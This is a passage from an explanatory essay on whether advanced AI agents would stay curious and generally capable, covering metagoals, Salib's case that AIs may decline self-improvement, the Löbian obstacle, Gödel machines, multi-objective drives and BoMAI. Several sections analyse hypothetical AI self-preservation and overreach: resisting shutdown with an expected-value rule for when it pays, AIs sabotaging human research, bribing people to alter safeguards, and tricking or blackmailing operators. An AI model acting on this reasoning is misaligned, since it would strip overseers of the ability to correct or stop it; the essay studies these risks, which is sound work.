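The pressure on an agent to change its goals depends on the competition. Miller and colleagues say that an agent far more powerful than all others has no need to change its goals to please them. At the other extreme, many equally advanced agents compete for scarce resources, and any that falls slightly behind will die. Suppose each gives curiosity 30% of the weight in its goals. If one cuts this to 29% and uses the difference to become a more attractive ally, the others must follow or die, and the same happens again at 28%. Unless they can agree to stop, curiosity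 will survive only to the extent that it helps them compete.

### Goals about changing goals

Some designers might prefer an agent whose goals can improve, as long as they don't change too fast. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) proposes giving agents metagoals, which are goals about how their other goals should change. He doubts that designers can simply make part of an advanced agent unchangeable, because the agent might work around that part, or persuade or bribe somebody to alter it.

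One metagoal aims at stable goals. The agent spends most of its effort on its ordinary goals, but also tries to modify itself so that:

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t−N))

G(t) stands for the agent's goals at time t, N is a fixed interval, d measures how different two sets of goals are, and c is a number below 1. Each change must be less than c times the size of the one before. If c is 0.5 and the first change has size 1, the next must be smaller than 0.5 and the one after that smaller than 0.25, so the changes add up to less than 2. If c is 0.9, they could add up to almost 10. The metagoal makes the agent's goals settle down, but not necessarily close to where they started.

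Another metagoal is slow, measured change. The agent estimates how much its goals could plausibly vary over a given period and tries to bring that amount closer to a target. In a more demanding version, the agent limits how far its goals may move in each interval and searches for self-modifications within that limit, perhaps by simulating altered versions of itself. Goertzel thinks this would suit agents with far more computing power than the first general intelligences are likely to have. Even with such a limit, small changes can add up, so goals that may move by 0.01 per interval could move by 1 in 100 intervals.

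Goertzel also considers letting the agent gradually revise the metagoal and even d, its measure of difference. His proofs are only sketches based on theorems about processes that settle into a steady state. He lists seven ways the argument for stable goals could fail. For example, the agent might put too little effort into the metagoal, random events might change its goals faster than it can stabilize them, or later modifications might gradually weaken the metagoal.

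Goertzel adds that d might overlook important differences, which is a particular danger for a minor motive. Suppose batteries have 95% of the weight in an agent's goals and curiosity has 5%. If d simply adds up the changes in the weights, removing curiosity counts as only a twentieth of a complete change of goals. To preserve curiosity, designers would have to measure it separately. Goertzel says his approach could apply to properties other than the ones he studies, so a metagoal for curiosity alone is possible in principle.

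The asymmetry between ends and means applies to metagoals too. If the agent follows a metagoal only because it serves other goals, the agent will drop it when it no longer does. If the metagoal is an end, the agent has a reason to protect it, but designers could have protected curiosity in the same way by making it an end. The advantage of a metagoal is that it lets the agent gradually improve a flawed definition of curiosity instead of defending that definition forever.

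Metagoals might also encourage a useful kind of curiosity. Goertzel argues that an agent can control how its goals change only if it understands itself, so an agent with metagoals would have a reason to study its own workings and avoid becoming too complicated to analyse.

In practice, he expects agents to combine several metagoals and switch between them as circumstances change. An agent that found it could not survive or grow under either stable or slowly changing goals could set both metagoals aside and modify itself more adventurously. An agent in serious danger could therefore discard its prudence when it most needed it.

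## Would a prudent agent decline to make itself more capable?

An agent that is worried about losing its goals through repeated rewriting could refuse to rewrite itself. Omohundro and Bostrom expected most agents to do the opposite, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a capable agent would often have good reason to stay as it is. He makes three claims:

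1. An agent that could improve itself has reason to fear more capable systems, including improved versions of itself.
2. Such an agent would probably recognise this danger before it knew how to avoid it, so it would hold back.
3. Agents that wanted to hold back could do so together, despite competition.

If all three are true, self-improvement is fairly unlikely even once it becomes possible. "Fear" here means only that the agent acts to avoid something.

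### Why an agent might fear an improved version of itself

Salib takes his premises from the standard argument that advanced AI could endanger people. Capable systems with almost any goal tend to gather resources and protect themselves, and it is hard to ensure that a new system has the goals its maker intended. Both premises also apply when the maker is an AI.

Salib imagines AI1, a system trained to make paperclips, which is thinking about creating a more capable system, AI2. AI1 has several options:

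- **It gives AI2 a different goal, such as collecting steel.** AI2 may then take apart the hardware that AI1 runs on.
- **It gives AI2 a copy of its own objective.** If the objective rewards AI1 only for the paperclips that AI1 makes, the copy will reward AI2 only for those that AI2 makes. The two will compete for metal, and AI2 will be the stronger.
- **It trains AI2 on an objective that they share completely.** AI2 may still learn to value something else.

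The last problem arises because a system can learn a goal that only accompanied reward during training. AI1 may value bending metal into paperclips because bending earned it rewards. If AI2 discovers that casting them is more efficient, it may come to value casting. AI2 is better at the shared objective, but it uses up metal that AI1 wants to bend.

Salib cites an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

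AI1 would face the same problem if it retrained itself on new data instead of building a separate system. It also couldn't copy its real goal into the new version, because that goal is spread across billions of parameters in a form nobody can yet read. Exact copies would have the same goal, but they would be rivals if each wanted to be the one to bend the metal.

This shows that self-improvement is risky, but an agent might still think the risk worth taking. Suppose the agent's present prospects are worth 1, and an improvement would make them worth V if its goals survived and 0 if they didn't. An agent that maximises expected value will accept the improvement if the chance that its goals survive is above 1/V. That chance must be above 91% for a 10% gain, but only above 10% for a tenfold gain. Wanting to preserve its goals therefore won't by itself stop an agent from gambling on a large gain,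 unless it thinks success very unlikely. A prudent agent that accepts no more than a 1% risk of irreversible loss would turn down even the tenfold gain until it was 99% sure that its goals would survive.

### Which ability would come first?

Salib's second claim depends on the order in which an agent gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning an improved system, which means ensuring that the system shares the agent's goals.

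| Order in which the abilities appear | What Salib expects |
|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | The agent improves itself at first, then pauses |
| Improve, align, recognise | It improves itself without pausing |
| Recognise, improve, align | It waits until it has solved alignment |
| Recognise, align, improve | It waits until it has solved both problems |
| Align first, then the others in either order | It improves itself as soon as it can |

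Salib considers the third row by far the most likely. Recognising the risk requires an agent to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. Deliberate self-improvement requires the same understanding plus expertise in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because few ways to build a more capable system would preserve the agent's goals. When Salib wrote, most people could follow the arguments about AI risk, and GPT-4 could explain them. Only a handful of people could advance the state of the art, and nobody had solved alignment.

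He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have a say. The prediction concerns agents that decide for themselves whether to improve. It doesn't cover tools that people use to improve AI if those tools have no model of their own goals.

The ranking is less certain than it looks, because an agent might find improvements by trial and error without understanding its goals, much as evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Salib accepts that this is possible but expects it to be less reliable than deliberate research. Also, a language model that can explain a danger won't necessarily act on the explanation.

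### Trusting a successor one can't predict

An agent that builds a successor better at choosing actions must usually trust choices that it can't foresee. If it could predict everything the successor would do, it could check that the successor was safe, but it could then also choose just as well itself. Similarly, a chess player who could predict every move of a stronger player could play just as well herself.

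In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They adopt the Vingean principle, that a theory of trust must allow for successors whose actions the original agent can't predict. To trust such a successor, the agent has to rely on general facts about it, such as how it makes decisions.

A proof would be the most secure basis for trust. Suppose the research agent that designs battery materials acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system of logic:

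1. The successor will meet situations that the agent can't foresee, so the agent can't check its proofs one by one.
2. The agent therefore needs a general principle: if the system proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. Löb's theorem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) discusses as a source of trouble for logical agents, limits this principle. If a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can already prove X.
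4. The agent can therefore establish the principle only for actions that it can already prove safe. If it could establish the principle for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones.

This failure of trust is usually called the Löbian obstacle (LessWrong, *Tiling Agents*). The agent can avoid it by giving its successor a weaker system of logic, which its own system can prove reliable. But each generation must then have a weaker system than the one before, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains. An agent that started 100 steps above the weakest system it could use and built a successor every week would run out in less than two years.

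Researchers have proposed other solutions. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes an unusual system of logic in which each agent can approve the next without changing systems, but suggests that the problem probably has no standard solution. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the same obstacle and offers two that avoid it.

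It is also dangerous for an agent to trust its later versions too easily. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* presents a model in which simple approaches either prevent an agent from justifying obviously safe rewrites or let it put off an important task forever. For example, each version might leave the task to the next, trusting it to do the work.

### The Gödel machine

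Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed an agent that rewrites itself only when it can prove that doing so is worthwhile. It begins with a program for its task, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms describing its hardware, its code, its rewards and what it knows about its environment. It then works as follows:

1. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove things about them.
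2. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would lead to more expected reward than leaving the program unchanged.
3. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its program unchanged, it keeps searching for a better rewrite, so it makes a change only if it can prove that waiting would be worse. It can also change its goals, but only if it proves that the change is better by its present goals.

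Some improvements are easy to prove. Doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher may clearly save more time than the change takes, even if the machine can't calculate how much reward it will earn. Schmidhuber also imagines a machine with a 100-year life that spends 10 years building faster hardware. If it earned nothing during that time, and otherwise earned reward in proportion to its speed, the new hardware would have to be more than 11% faster to be worth building.

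The machine must ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful, however large. Since limited rewrites are often easier to justify than complete ones, it may miss the changes that would help it most. Requiring proof doesn't protect its general intelligence either. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments a machine gets the most reward "by becoming dumb". If all it had to do was repeat one action as fast as possible, it might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He also describes a version that accepts any rewrite it can prove does no harm to its expected reward. That version could delete a skill it would never need, even if it gained nothing.

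An agent that reasons with probabilities may not need certainty. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to such agents. They give preliminary proofs that, under certain assumptions, an agent has no reason to modify itself if it chooses each action as it would have wanted to in advance. In the most realistic case, the agent knows how it will decide later but not what it will do.

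These results depend on strong assumptions. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and can't trigger further modifications. The agent must also judge the value of its later choice as accurately as if it knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The results help explain why an agent might decline to modify itself, but they don't show when it should accept a more capable successor.

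An agent that can't rely on its other decisions can do worse than necessary. In one of Demski and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it should choose red, which earns it at most $5 when it could have earned $10 by choosing green both times.

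### Reasons to go ahead anyway

Many improvements are small and easy to test. An agent could install a faster processor, or check that a faster algorithm gives the same answers as the old one. Salib agrees that better hardware is relatively low-risk, but says that a very large increase in speed might change the agent's priorities. Thorough testing can also take a long time. If a new chess program wins 51% of its games against the old one, with no draws, it takes about 10,000 games to show the improvement clearly. An agent would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that a change causes failures in fewer than one situation in 1,000, and the result would apply only to situations like those tested.

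Simple goals may be easier to pass on than complicated ones, because an agent that wants only paperclips has less to preserve than one that values battery research, learning, caution and human safety. If so, the motives meant to keep an agent generally intelligent could make it slower to improve than an agent with a simpler goal. But a simple objective doesn't guarantee a simple goal, as AI1's preference for bending shows. This objection is strongest for agents that can read and copy their own goals.

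Competition can justify an improvement that an agent should otherwise decline. Suppose an agent's current prospects are worth 1. An improvement would double that value, but it has only a 40% chance of preserving the agent's goals and would be worth nothing if those goals were lost. Its expected value is 0.8, so the agent should decline it. But if waiting carries a 30% chance that a rival will destroy the agent, and the improvement would remove that danger, waiting is worth only 0.7 and the agent should go ahead.

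This is why Salib needs his third claim. He suggests that AIs might coordinate better than people by showing one another their code, or by predicting what exact copies of themselves will do. The first few agents capable of self-improvement would also find it easier to agree than a large group would. They might sabotage human research to stop people from building something more powerful. But such agreements would be fragile, because if 99 agents held back and one didn't, that one could overtake the rest.

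An agent might also solve alignment before it improves itself, by setting restricted copies of itself to work on the problem and deleting each copy when it finished its task. Salib accepts that an agent would have no reason to hold back once it could reliably pass on its goals. His argument therefore implies a delay, and its length would depend on how hard alignment turns out to be.

Some agents may not care about continuity. The hedonistic agent, which judges each future step by the goals it will have then, would not object to a successor with different goals. An agent that cares about its goals but not about its own survival might let a better system replace it if that system shared its goals.

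### What could a cautious agent still change?

An agent can improve itself at several levels, which carry different risks:

| Level | Lower-risk change | Higher-risk change |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Adding memory | Running thousands of times faster |
| Learning | Storing new facts | Retraining the network that contains its goals |
| Code | Speeding up a subroutine | Replacing its main learning method |
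| Goals | Revising a sub-goal | Redefining a final goal |
| Outside resources | Buying laboratory equipment | Relying on an ally with different goals |
| Other agents | Building a tool for one task | Building a full successor |

A cautious agent would prefer the changes in the middle column, and these could still improve its performance greatly. Suppose it found ten improvements that would each double its performance on their own. Together they would raise it to 1,024 times the original level if the gains multiplied, but to only 11 times that level if each added an amount equal to the original performance.

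The changes in the last column are harder to reverse. An agent that rewrites the code it is running may crash before it can undo a mistake. If it changes a copy instead, it must eventually either switch off one version or let both run. A new version with different goals would have a reason to resist being switched off, and the old version might too if it distrusted the new one. An agent with plenty of time could avoid such changes, but one that expected somebody to shut it down soon might risk them.

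The safest improvements don't necessarily make an agent more general. A faster processor lets the research agent test more battery materials, but the agent might need a new learning method to handle unfamiliar kinds of problems. A prudent agent could therefore become much faster at what it already does and still refuse the change that would broaden its abilities.

Strong prudence could even stop ordinary learning. If an agent's knowledge and goals are stored in the same network, any retraining might alter its goals. By never retraining, the agent could keep its goals and skills intact. But if 5% of the kinds of problem it could handle went out of date each year, only about 60% would still be relevant after ten years.

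Like the survival agent, a prudent agent has a reason to learn if staying the same seems riskier than changing. But in a stable world with no rivals, staying the same may well seem safer, and prudence then gives the agent no reason to become more general. Curiosity would give it a reason, but an agent that valued learning for its own sake would have another goal to preserve when it modified itself.

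## Which other sub-goals are needed, and how do they combine?

An agent could be curious and prudent and still become less general. Curiosity rewards it for learning, but not for practising what it has learned. Prudence guards against losses that the agent recognises as serious and irreversible, but the agent may never see the gradual decline of a skill that way. The research agent that designs battery materials could start a new subject every month, take no unusual risks, and end up half-remembering a hundred subjects without mastering any.

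Other sub-goals could fill such gaps, but each brings problems of its own:

| Sub-goal | What it would add | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Practice, and mastery of what curiosity has only sampled | The agent sticks to tasks it already does well |
| Efficiency | A check on hoarding and on trivial questions | The agent deletes skills it rarely uses |
| Resource acquisition | Time, memory and equipment for learning | The agent competes with people for them |
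| Self-preservation | A future in which to use its abilities | The agent resists shutdown |
| Regard for people | Limits on how it pursues everything else | The agent cares about the wrong beings, or only about praise |

Most agents with an unfinished goal would pursue efficiency, resources and self-preservation as means to it, so designers have little reason to make them goals in their own right. Efficiency is especially risky as a goal in itself. An agent that saves storage only as a means will keep a rarely used skill if it has plenty of storage, but one that values free storage for its own sake may delete the skill even then.

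There is a stronger case for building in competence, because it is the closest to general intelligence itself. Its effect depends largely on how the agent measures it. Suppose the agent succeeds at 99% of familiar tasks and 40% of unfamiliar ones. It should avoid unfamiliar tasks if it values its overall success rate. If it instead values its score on a test that covers both kinds equally, it scores 69.5%, and practising the unfamiliar tasks is almost the only way to improve.

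### Dividing 100 hours between two motives

An agent with several motives needs a rule for settling conflicts between them, and the choice of rule can matter more than the list of motives. Suppose the research agent has 100 hours of computing time to divide between learning, which serves curiosity, and safety work such as checks and backups, which serves prudence. Its designers weight curiosity at 0.6 and prudence at 0.4.

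If returns are linear, every hour of learning adds 0.6 to the agent's total and every hour of safety work adds 0.4, so the agent should spend all 100 hours on learning. It would do the same with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, but it would switch entirely to safety work if the designers swapped those two numbers.

Now suppose each motive has diminishing returns, so that x hours are worth √x. The agent maximises:

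0.6√x + 0.4√(100 − x)

The best split is the one at which another hour would add equally to either motive:

0.6/√x = 0.4/√(100 − x)

Squaring both sides gives x/(100 − x) = (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, so the agent spends about 69 hours on learning and 31 on safety work. If returns followed a logarithm instead of a square root, they would diminish faster, and the split would be exactly 60 to 40.

Other rules give very different results:

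| Rule | Learning | Safety work | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, linear returns | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, square-root returns | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| Set points of 40 and 20 hours | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Hard limit of at least 20 hours of safety work, then the linear sum | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Strict priority for prudence | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A set point is a target that the agent can overshoot or fall short of, as with body temperature. The independent researcher Roland Pihlakas argues for set points in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025). He points out that eating twice the normal amount doesn't make up for having nothing to drink. He suggests penalising the squared distance from each target, so that one large deviation counts for more than several small ones.

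Squaring the shortfalls doesn't guarantee that every motive gets its minimum. If the agent had only 30 hours, it would minimise 0.6(40 − x)² + 0.4(20 − y)², where x and y are the hours of learning and safety work. It would spend 28 hours on learning and 2 on safety work, a tenth of the 20 hours that prudence requires. A hard limit would protect all 20 hours, but the designers would have to know that 20 was the right number.

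If safety has strict priority over curiosity, the agent does nothing for curiosity as long as one more check would make it even slightly safer. Pihlakas warns that an AI with too strong a safety constraint might use the whole universe's resources to verify that it was safe, and he recommends diminishing returns for safety measures too. In a separate proposal, he gives safety objectives as a group priority over performance but lets the agent trade the safety objectives off against one another. The agent still needs some point at which it counts itself safe enough to get on with its work.

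Another option is to concentrate on whichever motive is least satisfied. A strict version, maximin, ignores the other motives. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) explores softer versions, starting from loss aversion.

### Drives modelled on bodily needs

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory describes an agent with several built-in drives, and the AI researcher Joscha Bach developed the theory into a family of software agents called MicroPsi. These agents have physical needs (such as getting energy and avoiding damage), a social need for affiliation, and two cognitive needs (reducing uncertainty and feeling competent). The need to reduce uncertainty resembles curiosity, and the need to avoid damage covers part of prudence.

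A need in such an agent works like a tank that slowly drains. The emptier the tank, the stronger the urge to refill it. The agent picks one need to act on instead of adding them all into one score. It chooses roughly by multiplying the strength of each urge by the estimated chance of satisfying it. For example, an urge for energy with a strength of 0.8 and a 50% chance of success scores 0.40. An urge to investigate something with a strength of 0.5 and a 90% chance of success scores 0.45, so the agent investigates.

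The motive currently controlling the agent gets a small bonus, so the agent doesn't keep switching between motives. With a bonus of 0.1, an agent that had already started looking for energy would keep looking. Pihlakas describes the same difficulty in an agent that tries to keep hunger and thirst perfectly balanced at every moment. It would spend most of its time running between food and water, and would get too little of both.

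Drives that return after being satisfied are useful for an agent that should keep learning. Pihlakas notes that a person's need for novelty can be satisfied for a day and return the next. A similar drive could make an agent look for something new every day, even after it had learned most of what mattered. But multiplying a drive's strength by the chance of success works against unfamiliar tasks. If the agent thinks it has a 10% chance of mastering a new subject, a drive of strength 0.9 scores only 0.09.

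A set point can also make an agent too easily satisfied. Pihlakas sees a safety advantage in an agent that is content to stay idle once all its needs are met, but this is a drawback for general intelligence unless the needs return. A contented agent could also still cause harm if it met its own modest needs by building a tireless subordinate without such limits.

### Can language models keep two goals in balance?

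*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduced simulated worlds for testing whether agents can handle several objectives at once, including ones with set points. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) turned some of the same ideas into simple text exercises for language models. It tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in ten trials of 100 steps per exercise. After each step, the model received a separate score for each objective.

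Both models could usually keep one quantity near its target while random changes pushed it up and down. With two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, they often kept both near target for a while and then drove one far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini began increasing the amount it added by 5 units each time, and the quantity finished almost 11,000 above its target.

In another exercise, the models divided up to 10 units per step between two stocks with logarithmic returns. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with fairly even splits, but from step 11 it put everything into the same stock. The stocks started at 110 and 120 and finished at 1,076 and 154. By then, another 10 units would have earned nearly seven times as much in the neglected stock. An explicit hint to balance the two improved the results but didn't eliminate the failures.

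Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no overall failure rate, and in some trials the models did well throughout. The models are also far weaker than current ones. Still, the exercises show that telling a system about diminishing returns doesn't ensure that it will act on them. One explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer is that the models continued the pattern of their recent actions, whereas the research agent in the 69-to-31 example calculates the best split. Another is that training rewards linear combinations of objectives, which favour extremes. They suggest training models on curved returns instead, but haven't tested this.

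*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) argues that an agent whose representation of its goal drifts during a long task will misbehave even if its designers specified its values correctly. It proposes an architecture with two levels of regulation, in which an outer loop restructures the goal while an inner loop pursues it. With curiosity and prudence as sub-goals, the outer loop would have to detect when either had stopped influencing the agent's actions.

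### What changes as the agent grows more powerful?

A balance that suits a weak agent may not suit a strong one, even if the weights stay the same. The agent may run out of questions it can answer quickly. If each question takes four times as long to answer, x hours of learning are worth √(x/4) in the square-root example, and curiosity's share of the time falls from 69% to 36%. With logarithmic returns, its share stays at 60%, because the extra time per question lowers the agent's total by the same amount however the agent divides its time.

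With a set point, the agent instead spends more time on curiosity as questions take longer to answer. An agent that aims to answer ten questions a day needs 40 hours if each takes 4 hours. If each takes 16, it needs 160 hours, which is more than it has. Pihlakas warns that a need that can never be met will take up all of an agent's attention, and that the agent must sometimes abandon such a need.

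The better an agent gets at relearning skills, the more reason it has to delete them for efficiency. In the earlier example of a quickly relearned skill, keeping the skill took 1 hour a week and saved only half an hour on average. A competence motive would preserve it only if the agent valued staying competent at it more than the half hour lost each week. Designers who wanted the agent to keep 1,000 such skills would have to accept a loss of about 500 hours a week.

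The same level of caution can block more options as the agent's actions get bigger. Suppose a prudent agent rejects any experiment whose expected irreversible loss is more than 1 unit. An experiment with a 0.1% chance of destroying equipment worth 100 units has an expected loss of 0.1, so it is allowed. At a thousand times the scale, with the same chance of an accident, the expected loss is 100, and the agent would have to reduce that chance to 0.001% to go ahead. A more capable agent may well be able to do that for familiar work, but it will be hardest for the unfamiliar work that would broaden the agent's abilities.

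### Would a curious AI spare people?

Staying generally intelligent and being safe are separate properties. A chess program is harmless but narrow, and an agent could keep every ability it has while treating people as raw material. Some people have still hoped that curiosity would provide both. In April 2023, Elon Musk told the Fox News presenter Tucker Carlson that he wanted to build an AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe. He said it would be unlikely to annihilate humanity because people are an interesting part of the universe.

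The usual reply is that preserving people is an inefficient way to satisfy curiosity. The argument works only if keeping people alive teaches the agent more than any other use of the same land, energy and matter, which is a stronger claim than that people are more interesting than rocks. Even if people were the best subject available, the agent wouldn't need all of them. If every tenfold increase in the number of people it studied taught it the same amount, it could learn about 70% as much from 8 million people as from 8 billion. It might also learn faster by experimenting on people than by leaving them alone. An agent that sought information gain would also lose interest in people once it could predict them well.

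Prudence somewhat strengthens Musk's argument. An agent that wiped out humanity would destroy something it could never study again, possibly before it realised how much there was to learn. A prudent agent would want to keep the option of studying humanity. But it could do so with records, genetic samples and a small captive population, which is far from the future most people would want.

Prudence doesn't amount to kindness either. Steven Byrnes, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, points out that a ruthless AI that was afraid of getting caught would simply wait until it had a very good plan. He suggests building regard for people into an agent directly, using two rewards modelled on human social instincts:

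- **Sympathy:** the agent finds it rewarding to think that someone it regards as a friend is happy, and unpleasant to think that they are suffering.
- **Approval:** the agent finds it rewarding to think that such a person thinks well of it. In humans, Byrnes argues, this develops into pride, norm-following and a wish to respect other people's preferences.

An agent with only sympathy might keep everyone permanently drugged, and an agent that wanted approval might brainwash people into giving it. The agent might also have too narrow an idea of who counts and ignore people, or too wide an idea and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes was long undecided about whether an AI would stay considerate once it was too powerful to be caught. He now thinks it could if it took pride in being honest and helpful, but only in a certain kind of setup.

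He also considers whether sympathy would eventually crush the other motives. He replies that an extremely strong sympathy reward would crush them and an extremely weak one would do nothing, so some setting in between should do something useful without taking over. He concedes that the argument isn't airtight, and the effort-split example shows one reason. With linear returns, no setting in between works, because the agent switches from giving the motive none of its time to giving it all of its time as the weight passes 0.5. With square-root returns, any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 gives the motive between about 16% and 84% of the agent's time.

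Curiosity may contribute to this indirectly. Byrnes thinks that an agent that delighted in understanding things, and also had human-like social drives, might come to take pride in being honest and sharing what it had found out, though he is still unsure of the mechanism. He says that wanting to avoid confusion isn't in itself relevant to making an AI safe, since any agent with a goal will want that.

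### Prudence and the off switch

Shutdown is the kind of irreversible loss that a prudent agent tries to avoid, so the foresight that leads it to back up its skills also gives it a reason to disable its off switch. Suppose an agent values each of its next 1,000 days of operation at 1 point and would lose 10 points by resisting shutdown. It should resist if doing so would raise its chance of surviving by more than 1 percentage point.

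Pihlakas argues that agents with set points would be easier to interrupt. Such agents expect their targets to change, so they have less reason to plan far ahead, and once their needs are met they have no strong reason to prevent people from giving them new ones. This is plausible for an agent whose targets concern its work. But if one of its targets is to stay in operation, shutting it down takes it as far from that target as possible.

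A shorter horizon would help more reliably. If the agent in the example cared only about today, it could lose at most 1, so it wouldn't give up 10 to prevent that loss. But a short horizon also removes much of the agent's reason to stay capable, so something other than its own motives would have to keep it learning.

### General ability without a motive to seek power

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an idealised agent along these lines. They call it BoMAI, for "Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence". It works as follows:

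1. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1.
2. Its life is divided into episodes with a fixed number of steps. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0.
3. Before each episode, the agent may hand over the whole episode to a human mentor. Like Mentee, it is more likely to do so the more it expects to learn.
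4. Otherwise, it chooses the actions that would earn the most reward in the current episode, according to its single most probable model of the world.

The agent can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves the room, and by then it has received all the reward it tries to maximize. Power outside the room is therefore useless to it. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis.

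They prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor, whatever task the operator rewards. In that sense, it has human-level general intelligence. They expect it to do much better than a human in practice. As with Mentee, the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero.

The sealed room isn't enough by itself, because the agent could be wrong about what its reward is. It might believe its reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory, and try to trick the operator into having someone alter that number later. If nobody has ever altered the memory, this model fits the agent's experience exactly as well as the true one.

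To deal with this, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's initial weight by a factor β, which is below 1. If β were 0.5, a model that needed ten extra cells would start with about a thousandth of the weight it would have without that penalty. A model in which rewards depend on events outside the room has to track those events as well as the room, so it should need more cells. As β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1.

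The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The truth is among its hypotheses.** The agent must give some initial weight to the true world and to the mentor's true way of behaving. This makes it far too demanding for any real computer.
- **Dangerous models need more memory.** Any highly accurate model that gives the agent a reason to influence the outside world must use more memory during an episode than the true model does. Cohen and colleagues offer only indirect evidence, which is that successful programs on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments.
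- **The room and computer stay secure.** No information leaves while the door is closed, and nobody tampers with the computer.

The safety guarantee also applies only in the long run. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would be harmless earlier too, because it would learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. Even a harmless agent might give answers that were convincing instead of correct, since the operator rewards whatever seems right. It might also try to blackmail the operator, although the operator could defeat most threats by doing nothing after leaving the room.

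BoMAI has no motive to stay generally intelligent. Its designers fixed its learning rule, and the assumption about tampering means it can't change that rule. If it could rewrite itself, it would have no reason to keep any ability it needed only in later episodes, and it would delete its learning rule if that earned it slightly more reward before the door opened.

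## What do experiments with learning systems show?

The proofs about BoMAI, Inq and other idealised agents assume a learning rule that works as well after a billion steps as after ten. Most practical systems learn with artificial neural networks, which can become worse at learning as training continues. A neural network consists of layers of simple, connected units. Training repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to reduce the network's errors.

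In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks can keep learning if training never stops. They found that standard methods gradually destroy a network's plasticity, its ability to learn new things. This differs from forgetting, in which a network loses old skills but may still learn new ones.

### Networks that stop learning

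One experiment used photographs from 1,000 classes. A network learned to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 photographs, and the researchers tested it on 200 others. They then gave it a different pair of classes, and repeated this thousands of times. The tasks didn't get harder, so a falling score meant the network was getting worse at learning. Networks classified up to 88% of the test photographs correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, a much simpler model, and some did worse.

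In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to recognise five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. Its training still included the old classes, so forgetting couldn't explain a decline. They compared it with networks trained from scratch on the same classes. The experienced network was more accurate at first but began to fall behind after 40 classes. With all 100, its accuracy was 5% lower than a new network's.

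The decline was worst in a simulated, roughly ant-shaped robot that earned reward for moving forwards quickly and efficiently. It learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that developers also use to train language models. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every attempt, although the floor and the reward were the same as at the start. Most units in its network had become dormant, meaning they were hardly ever active.

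The reward for walking was as large at the end as at the beginning, so the robot didn't fail for lack of an incentive. A curiosity bonus would be another reward that could change what the robot tried, but training would still have to store the results in the same network. This is an inference, because Dohare and colleagues didn't set out to test curiosity. A curious robot might have gathered more varied experience, but variety isn't enough, since the networks that classified photographs lost their plasticity even though they kept receiving new material. In the grid experiments by Singh and colleagues, an extra reward was enough because the agents' learning method kept working throughout their lives.

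### Replacing the least useful units

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small amount of random change to ordinary training:

1. After each ordinary update, the algorithm estimates how much each unit contributes to the next layer.
2. It sets aside any unit that it replaced recently, to give that unit time to become useful.
3. Every so often, it takes the least useful of the remaining units and gives it new, random incoming weights.
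4. It sets that unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit has no effect on the network's output until training gives it one.

The estimate is a running average:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × |h| × (sum of |w|)

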